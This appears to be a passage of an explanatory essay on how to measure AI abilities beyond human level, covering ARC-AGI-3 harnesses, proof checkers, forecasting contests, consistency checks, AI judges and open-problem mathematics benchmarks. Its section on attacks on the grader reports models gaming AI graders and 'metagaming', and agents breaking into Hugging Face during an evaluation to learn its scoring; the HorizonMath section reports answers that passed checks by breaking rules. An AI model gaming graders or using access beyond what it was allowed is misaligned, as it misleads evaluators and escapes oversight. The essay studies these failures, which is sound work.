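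ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that a task takes people about 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

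AI systems have since caught up. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, with ten models released since June 2026 tied at 98.5%.

Smaller systems improved too. In ARC Prize's annual competition, which requires systems to run offline, the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

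Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model invent millions of grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. A high score after that much practice shows that a system is good at grid puzzles, but it is much weaker evidence of how efficiently the system would learn something unfamiliar.

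### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

The foundation tried to make practice on similar games less useful. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately different from the 25 public ones. The designers also used a novelty test similar to Kolmogorov complexity. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

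If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%. If it needs five times as many as people, it gets about 4%, and the testers stop it there. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes four of five levels can get at most 67% for the game.

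Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person could still fail many of them.

Frontier models scored 0.5% or less at the launch. The table shows later scores. Its September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

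| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (standard harness), 99.9% (adapted harness) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard harness), 100% (adapted harness) |

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

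The official score can hardly register anything better than that. Without a cap, completing a level in half as many actions as a human would earn 400%. The foundation gives only a little extra credit for beating people, so that a single lucky shortcut doesn't distort the results, and no total can exceed 100%. Testers could remove the cap, which would separate superhuman systems for a while, but every game takes some minimum number of moves, and a newcomer needs a few more to discover the rules.

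The score also measures efficiency only in actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without penalty. A score based on money would still have favoured people. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human participants cost about $13 per attempted game, before small bonuses for success.

### One model, two harnesses

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what information the model retains. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

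Memory matters more here than extra reasoning. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, the model scored 96.7% with the adapted harness and effort set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness at maximum effort. In games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapted one, perhaps because it did not have to work out the same things again.

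The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the headline score depended on the harness. But the adapted harness did not supply the rules of any game, so the model must have been able to work them out. The 62.7% score shows how well it can do this while relying on its own notes. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, because it gives every company's model the same conditions, but the adapted one is closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their earlier moves, although they had no scratchpad.

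The ARC Prize Foundation describes a harness containing advice about the games, which researchers at Duke University developed using three of the public ones. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the improvement reflects the researchers' ingenuity, and it did not carry over reliably to new games.

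Scores are comparable over time only when they come from the same harness. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% show a modest improvement between September and November. Comparing 62.7% with 100% would suggest a much larger gain, but most of that difference came from the testers changing the software. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, but its summary list shows one score per model without naming the harness.

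Neither score proves that a system has reached AGI, as ARC Prize points out. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The designers also discarded every game that too few people could solve, so even a perfect score cannot show whether a system can learn something that people cannot.

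### SuperARC

SuperARC, a test that Hector Zenil's team at King's College London introduced in April 2025, drops the requirement that people can solve the tasks. It asks AI systems to predict sequences and to find short programs that generate them. Testers can make the tasks harder by choosing sequences with greater algorithmic complexity, which need longer programs.

Given the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a system could write a program that just prints those five numbers. That program is correct but doesn't predict what comes next. A program that prints the squares of 1, 2, 3 and so on uses the rule behind the sequence, so it can continue it.

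Good compression and good prediction go together because an efficient code needs −log₂(*p*) bits to store a symbol to which the system gave probability *p*. To store 1,000 binary digits, a system that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability needs 1,000 bits, while one that gives the correct digit a probability of 99% each time needs only about 15.

According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the leading language models of the time generally did not get beyond "print" solutions, and newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The researchers concluded that language models were not clearly moving towards AGI or ASI, and that progress might require combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates explicit rules.

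These results are too old to show much about current models, since they date from about the time o3 was scoring 3% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra invents a compact symbolic shorthand for objects, rules and plans in its notes during ARC-AGI-3 games. Marcus, who had praised SuperARC in the university's announcement, called the shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating" after years of arguing for symbolic models of the world. Language models may therefore be able to acquire the kind of reasoning that Zenil's team thought they lacked.

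It is also unclear how well a SuperARC score measures general intelligence. A specialised compression program could score well without being able to plan a journey, and good scientists might do badly on the more complex sequences. Legg and Veness considered an earlier sequence test incomplete for a related reason, which is that the test-taker never has to explore. With short sequences, the choice of reference machine also becomes a problem again, because a few extra bits for a command can outweigh any real difference in complexity.

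SuperARC does have one important advantage above human level, which is that testers can check answers they would never have found themselves. If a system finds a shorter program than they knew, they can run it and count its bits. But they can't generally prove that no shorter program exists, so they don't know how close the system is to the best possible answer.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

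Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, but uses people as the reference point. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues also emphasize learning but want to drop the human reference point.

They argue that people seem general only because we judge generality by what people can do. Magnus Carlsen is often considered the best chess player in history, but he is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. We call him good at chess because other people are worse. Human minds evolved to handle a limited range of tasks, and we rarely notice the tasks we can't attempt.

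Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

They also reject Legg and Hutter's measure, because no system with finite resources could be strong in all computable environments. Instead they define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that a fixed list of skills would never be complete and would tie progress to human abilities.

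Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that tries to learn everything spreads its resources too thinly. The evidence since February 2026 is mixed. OpenAI reports top scores in mathematics, computer use and cybersecurity for a single model, GPT-6 Astra. They could answer that such models may specialise internally, by sending different tasks to different parts of the network. A benchmark of learning speed would work either way.

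Learning speed is hard to measure. Which of two systems learns faster can depend on the target accuracy. For example, system A might reach 90% accuracy on a new task after 10 hours and 95% after 100 hours, while system B reaches 90% after 20 hours and 95% after 40. More hardware can also shorten the hours without reducing the amount of experience a system needs. And a system that practised the task during training will seem to learn it instantly, which is why Chollet took prior knowledge into account.

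The definition of SAI also depends on human interests. It refers to people directly by requiring a system to exceed them at their own tasks, and indirectly by limiting the other tasks to those with "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues added that condition to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but they have not defined utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as options and consider the choice largely separate from their argument.

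A measure of general intelligence that does not depend on human scores still needs a benchmark, because the testers have to choose some tasks. If they included every learnable task, they would need to weight an infinite set, as with Legg and Hutter's environments. If they choose useful tasks, people, for now, have to decide what is useful.

Human interests can determine the task without limiting the score. For example, testers could choose a new reaction whose product people want, set a target yield, and count how many experiments each AI system needs to develop a catalyst that reaches it. That number could keep falling long after the systems had surpassed every chemist.

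## Checking answers that no human could have produced

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. For example, a chemist who could never have designed a catalyst can still measure the yield of the reaction it speeds up.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, will find a factor on the 23rd attempt, 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The gap in effort between finding the factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. Nobody is known to have factored a 617-digit number of the kind that protects internet traffic, but a laptop can check two proposed factors almost instantly.

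Testers can grade answers they could never have found if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The grader needs nearly as much understanding as the author when the two tasks are close in difficulty, as in choosing the better of two research plans.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A tester gives it a precisely written statement and a proposed proof, and Lean accepts or rejects the proof.

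A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing them as 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is also even. In Lean, each of these steps has to follow from a rule of logic or an earlier result. A small program called the kernel checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is. People can therefore know that a proof is correct even if none of them can follow it. This also helps when there are too many proofs to read closely. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean.

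Testers must also check that the system has proved the right statement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a checker that Lean's developers maintain. It compares the submitted theorem with the testers' own copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. The testers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

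The weakest point is usually the translation of the question into Lean. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this might write that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers, which is false in Lean because (3 − 5) + 5 = 5. A system could refute the statement without proving anything about the question its author had in mind.

Ordinary mathematical language can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the "density" of a set, a term that has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. People have to read the formal statement to catch such problems, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

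A rejection from Lean is weak evidence that a system lacks mathematical ability. The system may have a correct argument that relies on standard results missing from Lean's library, which it would have to prove first. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, but the theorem may not be interesting and the proof may not contain a new idea. Experts still have to judge that, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take a long time.

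### Programs that test an object

The answer to some questions is an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, and a program can test whether it has the required properties. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. Polynomial formulas can turn each point in space into another point. The conjecture is that such formulas can be reversed if a certain determinant calculated from them is the same non-zero number everywhere. A program can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points end up in the same place.

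A program can also score an answer instead of just passing or failing it. It might count the multiplications an algorithm uses to multiply two matrices, and that count can keep falling even after it drops below the human record.

But the required object may not exist. If it doesn't, every system fails, and the testers can't tell whether the systems were too weak or the task was impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the developers of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of this kind, estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable. Lean avoids most of this difficulty because a system can prove that a statement is false.

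The program may also test a weaker condition than the question requires. Suppose the task is to find the exact value of e^(π√163), and the program accepts any answer within a trillionth of it. The program would then accept 262,537,412,640,768,744, even though e^(π√163) is not a whole number.

A checking program can also reject a correct answer. In July 2026, two problems were removed from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

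### Later events

For questions about the future, testers can wait and see what happens. A system gives a probability, and the testers score it once they know the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe a common rule, the Brier score:

(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

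This rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true probability is *p*, the average score works out as

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

A forecaster can reduce (*f* − *p*)² to zero by answering *p*, but greater intelligence can't reduce *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from chance. For an event with a probability of 70%, the lowest possible average squared error is 0.21.

A forecasting score means little until we know how predictable the events were. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record would be unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Testers therefore have to compare forecasters on the same questions.

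Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores, where a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
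| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. That figure implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either team could have been several points better. Confirming a lead as small as 0.26 points would take about 600 times as many questions. The spring round had 297 scored questions for the bots, according to Metaculus.

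Professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking of individuals and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, which they can enter without being eligible for prizes (Metaculus, announcement of the summer bot tournament, 2026). On 20 August, they held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time that AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). These results are compatible with the professionals' lead in the other contest because the questions and human opponents were different.

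Grading predictions against real events can fail if the AI has access to the outcomes. Lee and colleagues explain that some early studies overestimated AI's forecasting ability because the models had already read about the outcomes in training, or because their searches returned articles published afterwards. Questions about events that have not yet happened are the safest, but they make the test slow because graders must wait for the outcomes.

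A forecaster can also copy someone else's judgement. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. A program that only repeated the price would have done very well on these questions.

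This complicates the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. The two forecasters that came closest to beating the market price were a bot and the median superforecaster, so some of the parity on market questions may come from both staying close to that price.

### Contests between systems

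Testers can also let systems compete with each other, as chess engines do. Such contests have no human ceiling, but their results, and the Elo ratings that summarise them, show only relative strength. If two evenly matched systems improve equally, each will still win half of their games.

Matches between systems may not give a clear ranking, because A can usually beat B and B can usually beat C, while C usually beats A. A champion may also have a weakness that its usual opponents never exploit. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) notes that researchers have defeated strong Go programs with simple strategies designed against them.

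Fluri and colleagues also point out that a chess result shows which player was stronger overall but not which moves were mistakes. When the players are far better than any person, nobody can reliably say whether a particular move was good.

### Consistency checks

Fluri and colleagues proposed a way to find some of those mistakes. Testers ask several related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way. If the system's answers don't fit together, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

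Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for next year:

- A: "Norway wins the competition" – 40%
- A or B: "Norway or Sweden wins the competition" – 30%

If Norway wins, then Norway or Sweden wins, so a win by either country must be at least as likely as a win by Norway. But the forecasts give Norway alone a probability 10 percentage points higher than they give the two countries together. At least one of the forecasts must therefore be wrong by 5 points or more, because two smaller errors could not add up to 10.

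A bettor could exploit the mistake. The forecaster should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Norway wins, and to sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if either country wins. The bettor takes the other side of both trades and keeps 10 cents. If Norway wins, the two payments cancel out. If Sweden wins, the bettor gains another dollar, and if neither wins, no more money changes hands.

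Passing such a test doesn't show that the forecasts are right. If the forecaster raised the chance for "Norway or Sweden" to 45%, the answers would be consistent, but Norway's true chance might be 2%.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, with rules such as "the evaluation should not change after a player makes the only legal move". A useless program that called every position a draw would pass all of their tests.

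The chess engine Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, but its ratings are not always consistent. When researchers rotated or reflected boards in ways that could not affect the outcome, its rating changed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of the boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move, but its estimate of the player's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% once the move was played.

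Such failures become harder to find as a system improves. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of three to seven. Deliberately looking for bad cases uncovered up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts in 2023, then tried prompting it to consider each question together with its opposite. The table shows how often its answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

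| Rule | Original prompt | Prompt with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt helped with the rule it targeted but not with the others. Current systems are much better forecasters than GPT-4, but they could have the same problem. Training a system to pass known checks may fix the errors those checks catch without making its picture of the world more accurate, so testers should keep some checks secret.

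### Human and AI judges

When work has no formal test and no clear later outcome, someone has to read it and judge how good it is. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 mathematical submissions without knowing who or what had written them. The referees could assess novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but their judgements were subjective, and testers would have to repeat the review for every new system.

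AI judges are cheaper, but they are useful only if they judge well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the two scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

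The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would do so 77% of the time. Random guessing would score 50% on average, but on a test this short the score would typically vary by about 5 points, so the model's 10-point lead is only about twice the typical variation.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and one scored below it. The low scores could partly be bad luck, but they don't suggest that this kind of judgement is improving as fast as mathematical ability.

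The test may also have allowed too little time. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that the model used very little reasoning. More effort might change both the model's choices and the experts' labels.

Even under ideal conditions, TASTE could not identify superhuman judgement, because an AI would lose a mark for rejecting a proposal with a flaw that every expert had missed. Testers could instead fund both proposals and compare the results years later, but that would be expensive, and luck affects how research turns out.

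AI judges may also share a bias, in which case asking several of them won't help much. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise flawed methods in machine-learning proposals and found that the models were persistently too optimistic.

### Attacks on the grader

Exploiting a grader may be easier for a capable system than doing the work. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000. A system that can try 20,000 different bad answers has about an 86% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). The same error rate would hardly matter if people each submitted one honest answer, so a grader that worked well for weak systems can fail with strong ones.

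Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if it is not what the user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

An AI can also attack the grader's computer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Testers should therefore keep the grader on a separate machine, give it only the finished answer, and check the test records for unexpected behaviour.

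### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can also make mistakes when they write the answer key. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most answers were hard-to-guess numbers that a program could check against the key.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected answer matched the model's.

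The specialists could settle these disagreements because they could still follow the calculations. If they cannot follow a future system's reasoning, they will know that its answer differs from the answer key but not which is wrong. They would then need another kind of check, such as an experiment or a formal proof.

Rechecking only the disagreements can also miss shared errors. Chandra and colleagues found that most models did about as well without web search, which suggests that they had memorised much of the research literature. If a published formula is wrong, a specialist and a model may both use it and get the same wrong answer, and nobody will recheck it.

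The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The person who set it had an unusual advantage, because they could start with an equation and draw its curve, while the model had to work backwards from the curve.

### Questions set by an AI

If people run out of hard questions, perhaps an AI could set some for them. *Measuring ASI* (2026), an essay on a technology blog, proposes that a system is "obviously an ASI" if it can write a test that meets three conditions:

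- Human experts can't answer the questions, even with existing tools.
- People can easily verify the answers once they see them.
- The system has the answer key.

The Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* argues that some recent mathematical results, including the Jacobian counterexample, meet this standard.

A very simple program can produce a problem that, as far as anyone knows, no human expert can solve with existing tools, along with an answer that anyone with a computer can verify. The program picks two random primes of about 309 digits each, multiplies them, and gives the product as the number to factor. This takes no intelligence, because the program starts with the primes and never has to factor their product.

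A fourth condition, added to the essay in February 2026 to address this kind of loophole, requires the AI to be able to solve its own test without the key. The simple program fails because it can't recover the primes once it has deleted them.

Testers would have to apply this condition carefully. They could give the questions to a fresh copy of the system, but two copies may make the same "random" choices, so the second might guess the primes without factoring anything. They could instead generate the primes themselves, using a reliable source of randomness, or ask a different AI to solve the problem. But a failure by the other AI would prove little, because it might be less capable.

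In an early version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a task in which people had to guess a 20-word sentence from the initials of its words and some numerical clues, which again relied on a secret. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words for people to find the rule that connected them, but its attempt to explain the rule revealed that the first word broke it.

Factoring any 617-digit number would be a superhuman achievement and very easy to verify, but a system might manage it through a single discovery about factoring. To show superintelligence, the system would also need to succeed at many unrelated kinds of task. People can already set the factoring question themselves, so an AI examiner is useful mainly for questions they would not have thought to ask.

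An AI that writes its own exam can choose the subjects it is best at. To compare two systems fairly, testers would need to have each one answer the other's questions, with rules that stop either from relying on secrets.

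## Unsolved problems in mathematics and science as test questions

Mathematicians have written down thousands of precise questions, called open problems, that nobody has answered. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and a model that solves an open problem has done something no person had done. In 2026 testers began to rely on these problems, partly because AI had solved nearly everything else they could set.

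### How FrontierMath ran out of questions

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built FrontierMath from mathematics problems with known but mostly unpublished answers. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the first three tiers as 300 problems that can take experts hours or days. Tier 4 added 50 harder problems, and Epoch AI kept 48 of them private.

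In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Decoder also reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems (31%) in the same period. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September. Later that month, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before.

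OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which might have helped its models. But an Anthropic model scored 88% without that access, which suggests that the access explains little of the rise.

Epoch AI could write a fifth tier, but someone would still have to know every answer, so the test would again be unable to measure ability beyond that of the people who wrote it.

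### Unpublished proofs

One alternative is to use problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took ten questions from their own research and posted them in February with the answers encrypted. Anyone could try them, and nobody formally graded the results.

The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves, with 24 hours per system and no human help. They had already tried the problems on several models, none of which solved any of the final ten. The referees gave each anonymous proof one of four grades:

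- essentially flawless
- needs minor revisions
- needs major revisions
- rejected

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned one of the top two grades. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. That failure is informative because the organisers knew that a proof of at most eight pages existed, whereas an open problem that a system fails to solve may be impossible.

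Keeping a proof unpublished does not keep similar proofs out of the training data. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar result. Several of the submitted solutions reused his terminology and labels without citing him.

In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round, with ten new problems:

| System | Correct answers | Cost |
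|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness built on GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second round. With only ten problems, that could be luck. A system that can solve 70% of such problems would get nine or more right about 15% of the time, and five or fewer about as often. But each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so First Proof will soon need harder problems too.

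Testers could also take a famous solved problem and hide the mathematics that led to the solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak to have a theorem prover decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory. Testers would know that the task is possible and how much theory people needed for it. But they would need a system that had never seen most of modern mathematics.

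### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems and had expanded it to 50 by the end of July. Each problem asks for an object or an algorithm and comes with a program, called a verifier, that checks answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement gives the example of finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, called M23. A computer can quickly check the symmetries of a given polynomial, but no known search method could find one with this pattern.

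Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that models get four tries at each problem. Epoch AI does not publish percentage scores, because it retires a problem once someone has solved it. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, because Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems are impossible, which leaves 30 to 45 solvable. A system that solved 30 might have solved all the solvable problems or only two-thirds of them.

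HorizonMath uses similar problems, but its verifiers are public. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 113 problems, ten of which people had already solved. Some require finding an object that may not exist. Others require improving on a published record or finding an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate.

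In one of the record problems, the system must write seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row starts at 0 and increases, and no difference between two numbers in the same row may occur anywhere else in the table. The aim is to keep the largest number small, and the published record is 112. Each row has 15 differences, so the table needs 7 × 15 = 105 different ones, and the largest number must be at least 105. The record can therefore be lowered by at most 7, and perhaps not at all.

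For the formula problems, a program checks whether the answer agrees with the known value to as many as 20 digits. A match is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not proof. The check is also easy to cheat, since a system can calculate the number by brute force or adjust a formula until it fits. Wang and colleagues use a language model to reject such answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved ten problems and gave another 50 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules.

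The best score on HorizonMath was 11.5%, from another configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 13 problems, seven of which people had already solved. The other six were among the benchmark's 103 open problems. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra.

UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions", takes unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The people who asked them wanted to know the answers, and the questions are not limited to problems with a checkable object. But a question may have gone unanswered because it is vague or because no expert saw it. Wang and colleagues consider UQ an unreliable measure of progress, partly because some questions are ambiguous, its verifiers are fragile and it needs help from the community.

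FrontierMath Erdős combines open problems with formal proof. The table compares it with the other mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Has anyone solved the problems? | What checks the answer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | yes | a program with an answer key | 98% (September 2026) |
| First Proof, third round | yes, but not in print | expert referees | 9 of 10 (October 2026) |
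| FrontierMath: Open Problems | no | a separate program for each problem | no percentage |
| HorizonMath | only 10 of 113 | programs and a language model | 11.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | not when the test began | Lean | 3% (September 2026) |

### FrontierMath Erdős

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems during the 20th century, which vary enormously in importance. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. The number of Erdős problems solved is therefore a poor measure of ability.

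Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, which listed 652 as open in August 2026. He chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. He judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

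For each problem, a model has to prove or disprove a statement in the proof language Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

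Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the solution did not count. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the testers used an older model's prices and accidentally gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. The recalculated cost of the third solution was $405.

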